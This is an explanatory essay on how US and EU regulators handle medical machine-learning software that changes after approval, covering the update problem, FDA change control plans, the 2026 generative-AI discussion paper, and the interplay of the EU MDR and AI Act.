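# "Regulatory responses to medical machine learning" by Minssen, Gerke, Aboy, Price and Cohen

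## The 2020 article and the problem of medical software that changes after approval

Medical machine learning (MML) is software that learns patterns from medical data and uses them to guide clinical decisions. A typical example is a program that flags signs of diabetic damage in photographs of the back of the eye. Regulators in the United States, Europe and most other places treat much of this software as a medical device, so the maker must show them that it is safe and effective. But software is easy to change after it is sold, and makers of MML nearly always have a reason to change it because more data have come in. *Regulatory Responses to Medical Machine Learning* (Minssen, Gerke and colleagues, 2020) compares how American and European regulators were handling such products.

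All five authors work on health law. In 2020 Timo Minssen was at the University of Copenhagen, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen were at Harvard Law School, and W. Nicholson Price II was at the University of Michigan Law School. Mateo Aboy was a senior research scholar at LML, Cambridge University's centre for law, medicine and life sciences. Several of them were connected through CeBIL, a Copenhagen research centre. Price's CV (2025) lists a core partnership there from 2018 to 2023, and LML described Aboy's co-authors as its CeBIL collaborators.

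Minssen and colleagues published the article in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* in April 2020, but the manuscript was already under review in June 2019. Eleven weeks earlier, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, had released a discussion paper on changes to machine learning software. They were therefore writing about rules that were still in draft.

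Minssen and colleagues ask how regulators will evaluate MML devices to ensure that they are safe and effective, and what else deserves attention in an international context. The article first covers the American and European approaches, then the wider concerns of data privacy, exportation, explanation, training set bias, contextual bias and trade secrecy. According to LML's summary, these questions call for regulation that keeps marketed devices safe and effective, and for policies tailored to low- and middle-income countries.

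### Locked, retrained and continuously learning software

Much MML reaches the market as software as a medical device (SaMD), meaning software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. For example, SaMD includes a program that analyzes scans on an ordinary computer, but not the code that steers the scanner's motor. Carolan, McGonigle and colleagues (2022), in *Technology-Enabled, Evidence-Driven, and Patient-Centered*, count software meant to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease as SaMD.

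A locked algorithm always gives the same output for the same input, while an adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour after release as it learns from new data. Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) report in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* that every machine learning product the FDA had reviewed by spring 2020 was locked.

Locked software can still get new versions, but the literature does not use the term "locked" consistently. The 2019 review *Current status and future trends of clinical diagnoses via image-based deep learning* classes two early products as locked: IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease, and Viz.AI, which looks for signs of stroke. It does so because only the manufacturer can modify them, by periodically training them on new data and checking the results manually. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*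 (2026) classes the same periodic retraining as "adaptive AI", along with software that updates itself in real time.

When a maker retrains its software periodically, it trains each new version in-house and can test it for as long as it likes before a clinic installs it. If the software learns continuously, its parameters change during use, and the next patient may get a version that nobody has tested. Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, therefore regard learning in real time, or close to it, as the harder case for regulators.

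### The update problem

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) used the term "update problem" for the question of whether a regulator should authorise only the version of a product it reviewed or also let the product keep changing. The problem follows from three premises, none very controversial on its own.

Approval rests on evidence about one version of the program. The maker runs that version on a set of patients, counts the errors and submits the results.

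A changed version may behave differently, and sometimes worse. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, recall a program for predicting deaths from pneumonia that learned to class asthmatic patients as low risk. The correlation in the data was real, but the usual explanation is that hospitals treated asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively, so fewer of them died. An adaptive program could learn a similar error after approval. It could also undergo catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old learning and performance suddenly collapses. Tampering can also do more damage to an adaptive program than to a locked one, because doctored data can spoil every later output instead of just one.

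The third premise is that locking the software has its own drawbacks. Mashar, Chawla and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms in Health Care*, complain that locking defeats what makes machine learning useful, its capacity to learn from feedback. Conditions in the clinic also change while the software stays the same. The patients may get older, or the hospital may buy another camera, so that the inputs no longer resemble the training data (covariate shift). The relationship between image and disease may also change, for example because a new treatment leaves marks that look like damage (concept drift). Gerke and colleagues want regulators to monitor for both, and for instability.

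A regulator can approve a single version, whose supporting evidence will go out of date, or approve future changes to the software before they exist. Reviewing every new version from scratch would avoid both problems in principle, but reapplication is slow, as *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and regulators in China and Japan have tended to approve locked versions despite the drawbacks. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026), a review of AI in gynecologic cancer care, reports that most medical AI now in use remains effectively locked. It also lists the threshold for reapproval after a change as unsettled.

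### Why "improvement" needs a definition

A rule that allows any change that makes a program better would be difficult to apply, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a program screens retinal photographs of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease it looks for. Its sensitivity is the share of diseased patients it catches, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears.

| | Version A | Version B |
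|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 95% |
| Missed cases (of 100 diseased) | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms (of 900 healthy) | 90 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Accuracy rises by 3.5 points from A to B even though the number of missed cases doubles, because healthy patients outnumber diseased ones nine to one, so a small gain among the healthy outweighs a large loss among the diseased. B produces 45 fewer false alarms but 10 more misses, so A is better if a miss is more than 4.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison also depends on the share of patients who have the disease. In a clinic where more than a third do, B is less accurate than A.

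According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026), China's device regulator, the NMPA, normally requires a new review when the algorithm itself changes. New training data require one only if performance then differs from the last registered version by a statistically significant amount, in either direction. This rule avoids the word "improvement", but somebody still has to choose the performance measure and the size of the test. With 100 diseased patients in each of two test groups, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% only just reaches the usual 5% significance level. With 50 in each group, the same fall would not reach it and would pass as a minor change.

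Now take four changes that the maker of version A might want.

(a) Retraining the program on more images from the same camera will often be the mildest of the four changes. But if most of the new images show healthy eyes, retraining could easily turn something like A into something like B.

(b) The change adds support for a new camera. The disease and the patients are the same, but colour, sharpness and field of view may differ, and the earlier errors were counted on images from the old camera.

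(c) The maker sells the program to patients for use at home. The code may stay the same, but the results mean something different. If only 20 of 1,000 home users have the disease, Version A, with the same sensitivity and specificity, catches 18 of them and raises 98 false alarms. Roughly one alarm in six is correct, compared with one in two at the clinic. Home users also have no clinician at hand to catch a mistake. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Direct-to-Consumer Medical Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Applications*, argue that regulation should work differently for such products.

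(d) Each clinic's copy could learn from its own patients. This is the only one of the four options that involves continuous learning, and it undermines the idea of an approved version the most.

### How copies drift apart

Under (d), every clinic starts with the same version A. One clinic sees mostly elderly patients with cloudy lenses, another sees young diabetics, and a third has a technician who throws out blurred photographs before they reach the program. Each copy adjusts to what it receives, and eventually two copies give different answers for the same photograph. Hatherley and Sparrow call these differences between sites synchronic variation, and the change in one copy over time diachronic evolution. They trace synchronic variation to differences in patients, data collection and staff habits, and point out that even small differences in the data can have large effects on what a program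 learns.

This means the regulator has to watch each copy, not just each product. It also makes a serious failure somewhere more likely. If each copy had an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of going badly wrong in a year, the chance of at least one failure across 200 clinics would be about 87%. Doctors who work at two sites would also have to learn how far to trust two programs with the same name.

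Makers can sometimes prevent the drift with federated learning, which trains one shared model across many sites without moving the raw data. All copies then change together. Hatherley and Sparrow see two drawbacks. Many hospitals cannot afford the necessary computing equipment and common data formats, and a shared model may serve particular groups of patients worse than a local one would. They think that in many cases the real choice is between letting copies diverge and not using adaptive software at all.

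### Is continuous learning research on patients?

Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* that before asking how to approve software that learns from patients, regulators should have asked whether the learning is medical research with the patients as its subjects.

They start from the Belmont Report, the 1978 American statement of research ethics. It defines clinical practice as intervention designed solely for the good of the individual patient, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to generalizable knowledge. Following earlier work by Melissa McCradden and co-authors, they say that the initial training of a model on patient data is research, and that learning after release is research too because it is the same process with newer data. They add that this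 learning is for the sake of later patients, since a patient whose photograph goes into the training data would usually have got just as good a reading from a copy of the software that didn't learn from it.

That gives the maker a motive that a treating doctor should not have. The product improves with use, so the maker gains if clinics run the program on people who don't need it, and data from patients with rare conditions is especially valuable. Sparrow and colleagues make one exception, for a device that learns from a single patient solely for that patient's benefit, such as an implant that gets better at predicting its wearer's seizures. The exception no longer applies if the results also improve anyone else's device.

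Sparrow and colleagues reject the claim that learning within limits a regulator has accepted puts nobody at risk, since the limits exist because of the risk. They also argue that a program can cause harm even if it only ever improves, because doctors who keep trusting it as much as they did last year will get some decisions wrong. Collecting data is a further burden. To learn from its mistakes, the retinal program needs data on which of the eyes it cleared were diseased, so somebody has to examine those eyes. Sparrow and colleagues admit that the worry about extra tests is somewhat speculative, but it seems fairly realistic for screening programs.

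Defenders of the "learning healthcare system" have a better reply. Ruth Faden and co-authors argued in 2013 that oversight should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, whatever its label. By that test, a copy that learns from routine follow-up records needs little scrutiny, while one that calls healthy people back for tests needs a lot. Sparrow and colleagues respond that adaptive software will often impose such burdens, and that its maker still doesn't have a doctor's relationship with the patient. The first point is a reason to apply Faden's test carefully, so their objection depends mostly on the second.

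Hospitals also routinely change their practices in response to their own data. They call this quality improvement, and it often escapes research review. Sparrow and colleagues concede that this description "looks more plausible" when a program learns at one site to improve care there, which is change (d), though they still resist it as a general label. Their case is therefore weaker when the learning stays within one clinic, particularly if the same patients return every year and benefit from it, and much stronger when the maker pools what the copies have learned.

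"Regulatory responses to medical machine learning" more convincingly rejects a comparison with surgical innovation. A surgeon who tries a new technique hopes to help the patient being operated on, while a patient whose data train a program gets no clear advantage over one whose clinic uses a locked version.

Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of a Boston hospital, proposed a different approach in a commentary in the same journal. He would supervise adaptive software much as senior physicians supervise trainees, according to Mitchell (2024) in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*. The comparison is reasonable in part, since trainees also change with every patient they see and nobody asks those patients to sign a research consent form. It is less helpful for deciding how to supervise the software, because a senior physician can ask a trainee to explain a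 diagnosis and many of these programs are too opaque for that.

If Sparrow and colleagues are right, ethics boards would have to review each use of adaptive software, and patients would normally have to consent, although a board could waive consent or accept it orally where the risk is low. Pooled learning would face a stricter limit, because some patients would be contributing data to an update that makes care worse for people like them. Sparrow and colleagues consider giving up continuous learning, confining it to devices that serve one patient, or exempting it from research rules, an option they find unprincipled. They also suggest letting a small set of devices learn under research rules and then releasing the result to everyone else. Most clinics would then receive a finished new version from the maker, which is closer to (a) than to (d), and a regulator would still have to decide whether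 to allow it.

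## How the United States reviews medical software and its later changes

When Minssen and colleagues wrote the American half of their comparison, the FDA had general guidance on changes to medical software, but only a discussion paper on approving changes to machine learning software in advance. Congress has since amended the device statute, and the FDA has issued final guidance on planned changes. The amendment and the final guidance apply only to software that counts as a device, and much medical software does not.

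### Which software counts as a device

Under American law, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA can therefore regulate a program that analyzes a retina for diabetic damage, but not one that analyzes it to let someone into a building. The building example comes from the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 6 and replaced on January 29.

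Congress narrowed the definition in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The act took out software for hospital administration, healthy living, patient records and the storage or display of data. It also took out some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a clinician decide what to do about a patient. Decision support is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements of the body.
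2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to that professional.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The retinal program fails the first criterion, as does any program that interprets scans. The line is less obvious for other data. The FDA treats one blood glucose result as medical information but the readings of a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so two programs that give the same advice about diabetes can have different legal status. Software that advises patients fails the third criterion, so a home version of the retinal program would be a device even if it used no images. The health secretary can also bring an exempt function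 back under review, after a comment period, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

A single answer from a program looks more like an instruction than a recommendation. Since January 2026, the FDA has held that a program giving only one answer fails the third criterion, but the agency won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. This is looser than an earlier final version, which dropped the enforcement exceptions the FDA had proposed in draft, according to the agency's slides.

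One of the new examples is a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA would not regulate this program, but it would if the program predicted an event within the next 24 hours or also used genetic variants with no established relevance.

### Can a clinician review a machine-learned recommendation?

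The fourth criterion suits older decision support software well. If a program warns that two drugs interact, the doctor can look up the interaction. A model trained on thousands of patient records may have no such rule for the doctor to check.

The FDA accepts that machine-learned software can still qualify. It recommends that the maker explain in plain language how it developed and validated the program, describe the data well enough for clinicians to judge whether the patients in it resemble their own, and report the results of clinical studies. The program should also flag missing or corrupted inputs for the individual patient. The recommendation to explain the basis applies even if the software is complex or proprietary.

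Most of this information tells a clinician how well the program has performed on other patients. In another of the FDA's examples, a program sorts patients with chronic back pain into surgical referral or conservative treatment. The doctor can see that the maker tested it on similar patients and that it had the right history for this one, but may still have no idea why it recommended surgery. The doctor knows enough to decide how far to trust the program. But to review the basis of the recommendation in the ordinary sense, the doctor would have to work through the case from scratch, and the program would then save very little time.

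The criterion is easier to meet because the statute bases it on what the maker intends rather than what clinicians do. Software could be exempt even if a hurried doctor accepted every recommendation without checking it. However, the FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check.

Exempt software has no approved version, so its maker can retrain it any number of times without asking the FDA, as long as the software still meets the four criteria. The hospital that uses the software then has to deal with the problem of updates.

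### How the FDA came to approve changes in advance

Makers of software that needs review take one of three routes. A 510(k) notification shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A De Novo request covers a new kind of device of low or moderate risk, and premarket approval covers the riskiest devices. Under the FDA's general guidance on software changes, a 510(k) device needs a new submission if a change could add a risk of significant harm or significantly affects clinical performance. The agency expected this requirement to apply to much of the retraining that makers of medical machine learning would want to do.

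The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, proposed a way to avoid repeated submissions. A maker could submit two additional documents with the original product. The "pre-specifications" would describe how the algorithm might change, and the "algorithm change protocol" would describe how the maker would carry out those changes, including the data, retraining methods, tests and release procedure. If a later change stayed within both documents, the maker would record it without making a new submission. If the documents needed revising but the intended use stayed the same, the FDA might conduct a "focused review" of the documents alone.

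The paper limited how much a maker could change a product this way. For example, a maker whose program used skin images to manage healing scars could not use its plan to make the program detect melanoma, because the medical stakes would be very different.

The FDA had already accepted advance plans for changes to some genetic sequencing tests, but it warned that the full scheme might need new legal powers. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, dates the first plans accepted for AI devices to as early as 2020, before Congress supplied the authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. A maker with an approved plan can now make the changes it covers without a new submission. Anyone who seeks 510(k) clearance by comparison with such a device must use the version the FDA reviewed,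 not one changed under the plan, so that those changes do not become the baseline for later devices.

The statute's name for the document is a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), it should have three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes the maker plans.
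- The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will develop, validate and release them. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

The guidance also calls for traceability between the first two parts, so that a reviewer can find the method for each planned change. The FDA's 2025 reissue applies to devices on all three routes.

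### The retinal program under a plan

Version A of the hypothetical retinal program catches 90% of diseased patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. Suppose its maker wants to retrain it on more images from the same camera, which is change (a). The maker would state this in the description and commit to a sensitivity of at least 88%. The protocol would cover where the images come from, who labels them and how the maker keeps test images out of the training set. The impact assessment should include the risk that a large batch of healthy eyes could make the program miss more disease.

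The maker could not release version B under this plan. B is more accurate than A, but its sensitivity is only 80%. The maker would have to drop B or make a new submission and argue openly that 45 fewer false alarms are worth 10 more missed cases.

A fixed minimum is also safer than a comparison with the previous version. If the plan let each version's sensitivity be up to two percentage points lower than the last version's, five updates could take it from 90% to 80%.

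The size of the test matters as much as the threshold. With 100 diseased patients in the test, a new version exactly as good as A would fall short of 88% about one time in five by chance. A version with a true sensitivity of 85% would pass about one time in four. If the maker produced ten such versions and tested each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passed would be about 94%. With 1,000 diseased patients, each kind of error would happen less than 2% of the time for any one version. A protocol that gives the threshold without the sample size and the number of attempts is therefore weak assurance that a version that passes is sensitive enough.

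Change (b), a new camera, also fits the scheme. The 2019 paper lists compatibility with scanners from additional manufacturers as a typical change of input. The maker would have to identify the camera and meet the same minimum on photographs taken with it. It could hardly do this for a camera that does not exist yet, since the guidance asks for specific, planned changes.

Change (c), selling the program for home use, exposes a weakness in the sensitivity threshold. The unchanged code still detects 90% of diseased patients, so it meets the threshold even though most of its alarms are now false. In 2019, the FDA was willing to consider plans for extending a product to new patient groups if the maker explained how it would gather the missing evidence. But home use changes the users from clinicians to patients as well as changing the population, so a new submission seems more likely.

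In (d), each clinic's copy learns from its own patients. The FDA foresaw this too, and the 2019 paper mentions adapting software to a local patient population or even to one physician's preferences, possibly by a fully automated process. The practical difficulty is testing each copy on enough patients. If one patient in ten has the disease, a clinic must examine about 1,000 patients to find 100 who have it, and it needs those 100 for each update of its copy. A small clinic might manage one weak test a year. The maker could instead test every copy on one central set of photographs, but that would show little about how well a copy had adapted to its own clinic, which was the reason for letting it learn.

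As of December 2026, it is hard to find a confirmed example of a device that the FDA has authorised to learn continuously in use. Plans for later changes of any kind were also rare in the first years, so the older rules on software changes continued to apply to most AI devices on the American market.

### Plans made in advance or continuous monitoring

Babic and colleagues, who named the update problem in *Science* in 2019, thought the FDA was misdirecting its effort. Health Data Management's *Researchers call on regulators to reduce risks of AI in medicine* reports that they wanted regulators to focus mainly on continuous monitoring and risk assessment, and less on planning for future algorithm changes.

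Locked software is the best reason to agree with them. A PCCP applies when the maker changes the program. If the program stays the same while the clinic's patients get older and sensitivity drops to 80%, there is no new version to test, so the 88% minimum never applies. The plan also covers only the changes the maker anticipated.

In its 2019 paper, the FDA expected makers with a plan to track real-world performance and report to the agency periodically, with a frequency that depended on the device's risk and maturity. But it added that new reporting mechanisms might need further legal authority, and the guidance that followed contains recommendations, which are not binding by themselves. A promise to monitor has more force once it is part of a plan that the FDA has authorised, but few devices have one.

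For the rest, the FDA relies heavily on MAUDE, a database of reported malfunctions and injuries. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic assessment of this kind, examining MAUDE reports on about 950 AI devices, and judged the system insufficient for evaluating the devices' safety and effectiveness. The retinal example suggests one reason. If a clinic's program starts missing 20 in every 100 diseased patients instead of 10, the additional 10 go home believing they are healthy. Nobody has an incident to report, and when these patients' sight fails years later, few people will connect it with an old retinal photograph.

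Better monitoring would have to include examining some of the patients whom the program cleared, which costs money and inconveniences healthy people. So the choice between plans and monitoring depends a good deal on how soon a program's results can be checked. If a program predicts whether a patient will deteriorate within a day, its prediction can be checked the next day, and a regulator could rely on monitoring to catch a decline in performance quickly. For slow diseases, regulators have to rely more on testing before release. Babic and colleagues are right that a plan cannot replace monitoring, but the retinal program needs both.

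### Generative AI and the 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI, which produces new text, images or other content, fits this scheme less well. According to MedTech Dive, the main difficulties are that such devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform many tasks and produce variable outputs, including false ones that look authentic. They also complicate the distinction between locked and adaptive software. A chatbot that words its answer to the same question differently each time is not locked in the FDA's sense, even if the model has not changed since its release.

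On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that, like its 2019 predecessor, does not commit the agency to anything. The paper leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches discussed.

The paper sorts risk along two axes, as Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The first is whether the software informs someone, directs them towards an action, takes action under a professional's supervision, or acts fully autonomously. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A program that summarises leaflets on eye care would be near the bottom on both axes, while one that changed a patient's insulin dose by itself would be near the top.

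The FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to review before sale, modelled on how doctors train, qualify and practise under supervision. The software would first undergo benchmark tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and other abilities. The maker would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the software on real cases without letting it affect care ("shadow deployment"), or by having clinicians judge its answers. Lenz points out that this is essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, and doubts whether new names will help. Her more serious criticism is that the paper doesn't explain how makers should specify what the device is supposed to do, although every pass mark depends on that.

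After sale, the maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of the output and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards is strong. Babic and colleagues recommended something fairly close to this in 2019. Lenz notes that the agency's device centre has already suggested this approach in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks but, in her experience, has been reluctant to adopt it.

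Many generative devices will also depend on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model supplied by another company. This creates a new version of the update problem, because the supplier can change the model when the device maker hasn't planned a change. Covington explains that the FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that the agency is asking how contracts and technical controls could help makers detect and handle a supplier's updates. Suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, and device makers could refer to it with permission.

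Covington also notes that the paper's risk scheme doesn't establish which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each risk level requires, or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes.

The FDA received more than 500 comments, which give conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but wants the FDA to refine them and to exclude software that falls outside the legal definition of a device. It warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

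Groups representing doctors and other providers are more concerned with who is held accountable for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. That argument is in tension with the decision-support exemption, which assumes that a clinician can check a recommendation independently.

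The FDA took five years and eight months to get from its 2019 discussion paper to final guidance on change control plans. At that pace, final guidance on generative devices would arrive in April 2032.

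## How Europe assesses medical software and its later changes

When Minssen and colleagues compared the American and European approaches, the European Union was about to replace its device rules with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which had passed in 2017 and was due to apply from May 2020. Just after the article appeared, EU legislators postponed that date to May 2021 because of the pandemic, so European makers of medical machine learning spent another year under a directive from 1993. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which covers the same software, and as of December 2026 its institutions still disagree about how much of that law should apply to medical devices.

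### Which software counts as a device in Europe

The leading European case on medical software is *SNITEM*, which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2017. Philips France sold a program for intensive care and anaesthesia. A doctor entered a patient's data and the drug they were considering, and the program warned of contraindications, interactions with other drugs and excessive doses. The program already had the CE mark, which lets a medical device circulate throughout the EU, but France also required a national certificate. Philips and SNITEM, a French trade association, objected that a member state may not add this requirement for a medical device. The Court therefore had to decide whether the program was one.

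The Court held that the software was a medical device. Minssen, Mimler and Mak, in *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, explain the two conditions it applied. First, the maker must intend the software for a medical purpose, such as preventing or treating disease. Checking a patient's data against a proposed drug meets this condition, but storing or transmitting records does not. The second condition concerns how the product acts, and the Court decided that software need not act in or on the human body to meet it.

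The European definition covers more software than the American one. EU law has no exemption for advice that a clinician can check independently, so an ordinary drug-interaction checker can be exempt from FDA review and still need a CE mark. The MDR also added "prediction" and "prognosis" to the list of medical purposes, so the program for long-term cardiovascular risk, which the FDA would leave unregulated, would probably be a device in Europe.

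Minssen, Mimler and Mak saw a weakness in relying on the maker's intention. Makers of wearables and fitness apps could try to avoid the rules by describing their products as lifestyle aids.

On July 2, 2026, the Court again considered the manufacturer's intention in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about plastic wristbands. A German fair-competition association had sued a distributor that sold blank patient wristbands without checking for a CE mark. The manufacturer's brochure cited statistics on medical errors and said the bands helped staff give the right drug to the right patient. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), a product is a device only if the manufacturer's statements about its use indicate a medical purpose and the product can objectively perform a medical function. The blank bands met neither condition because they only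 identified patients, which a name badge could do just as well.

Sidley's *Is my product a medical device* applies the test to AI tools. A program that transcribes a consultation or drafts a referral letter may count as administrative, while one that predicts deterioration, ranks possible diagnoses or suggests a dose is more likely to be a device. Some products do both, so the law firm advises makers to assess each function separately.

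The ruling makes it harder for advertising to turn an administrative product into a device. It does less to stop makers from avoiding regulation by disclaiming a medical purpose, because a product must meet both conditions to count as a device. An app that analyzes heart rhythms well could still fail the first condition if its maker disclaims any medical purpose. Osborne Clarke thinks that deleting medical language won't take a real device outside the MDR, and the Court interprets the maker's statements from the recipient's point of view. A bare disclaimer may therefore not be enough, but a maker who words everything carefully can probably still avoid the MDR in some cases.

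### Risk classes, notified bodies and changes to a certified device

The MDR sorts devices by rising risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under Rule 11, which covers software, a program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is also in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I, where makers generally certify their own products.

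The hypothetical retinal program is at least class IIa. A missed case can end in irreversible blindness, so a strict reader of Rule 11 could put the program in class III. The maker would reply that a case missed at one screening seldom leads straight to blindness, because the patient will normally be screened again.

A notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before the maker may affix the CE mark. Notified bodies are independent organisations designated by member states, and the maker chooses and pays one. The assessment covers the maker's quality management system and the device's technical file. According to Johner Institute's *Regulatory requirements for medical devices with machine learning*, the maker of a diagnostic device must prove the device's sensitivity and specificity. Very few notified bodies existed when the MDR took effect, and according to the Commission's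 reform proposal, which the Council of the EU has circulated, this created bottlenecks. Delays are especially awkward for software because each new version may need another assessment.

Under the MDR, the maker must tell the notified body about any change to an approved device that may affect its safety or performance. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new assessment or only an addendum to the certificate. For an addendum, it reviews just the change. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* points out that the MDR, unlike the AI Act, has no exemption for devices that learn.

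The MDR also requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended. If "repeatability" means that the same input must always produce the same output, no continuously learning program could comply. It might instead mean that each version must behave consistently, which an adaptive program could do between updates. Hogan Lovells raises the strict reading as a difficulty but does not claim that regulators have adopted it.

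### How the AI Act treats changes planned in advance

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It classes AI as high-risk if the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a notified body. Because Rule 11 puts diagnostic software in class IIa or above, it also makes machine-learned diagnostic software high-risk under the AI Act.

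The maker then has additional duties, which Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) list in *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, and proof of accuracy and robustness. Some of these overlap with duties under the MDR. The maker does not need a second certification procedure, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes that law's assessment part of the one under the MDR.

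Article 43(4) is the closest thing in European law to the FDA's change control plans. A "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new assessment. But if the system continues to learn after sale, changes to it or its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and they were part of the first assessment.

A planned retraining might therefore need no new assessment under the AI Act but still be a change that the maker has to report under the MDR. The MDCG (2025), a coordination group of national device regulators, tried to reconcile the two rules in answers it published with the EU's AI Board. As Hogan Lovells explains, the two bodies recommend that a planned change exempt under the AI Act not count as a reportable change under the MDR either.

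Hogan Lovells welcomes this reading but doubts that every notified body will follow it. The guidance isn't binding, and if a planned update injures patients, a court could still find that the notified body should have assessed it. Rulings of the EU Court of Justice have increased notified bodies' exposure to such claims, so a cautious notified body has good reason to insist on reviewing planned updates.

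Makers also have no European guidance on how to write a plan. The MDCG and the AI Board have indicated that guidance will come, probably based on a document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which regulators coordinate their rules. Hogan Lovells advises makers to follow that document for now by describing the planned changes, how new data will lead to them, how the maker will keep evaluating performance, and how it will handle the risks. The firm expects the exemption to cover only gradual changes that leave the program's function and intended use largely the same.

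### The timetable after July 2026

The high-risk duties for medical devices were originally due to apply from August 2, 2027. European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to August 2, 2028, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. These are the dates that matter for medical software:

- **August 1, 2027:** deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR.
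- **August 2, 2027:** deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because a product law already gives equal protection.
- **September 2, 2027:** deadline for guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale, including a voluntary template.
- **January 27, 2028:** end of an 18-month period in which notified bodies designated under product laws may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI without a separate designation under the AI Act.
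- **August 2, 2028:** the high-risk duties start to apply to medical devices.

The fourth date comes six months before the fifth, so the temporary power will expire before notified bodies need it most. In *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, Team-NB warns that its members, the notified bodies for medical devices, may have to apply for a new designation. The new regulation provides for a single application where the product law offers one, which should help, but another bottleneck seems quite possible.

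The delay also postpones the AI Act's Article 43(4) exemption for planned changes, because medical software won't be subject to the Act's high-risk classification until August 2028. A notified body that wants to accept a change plan today has to find a basis for it in the MDR.

Products already on the market get a grace period. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the duties apply, it may keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This sensibly avoids recertifying thousands of products at once, but it gives makers a reason to leave old software alone. For example, the owner of an ageing retinal program could avoid the new rules on data quality and bias by never significantly improving its design.

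### The proposal to put device law first

On December 16, 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023, that would also largely remove medical devices from the AI Act. The Act lists product laws in two sections of an annex. Its high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR. Only a few of its articles apply to products covered by the laws in Section B, and the EU is supposed to write comparable requirements into those laws. The proposal would move the MDR from Section A to Section B, which Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* describes as exempting medical AI from most of the Act's requirements.

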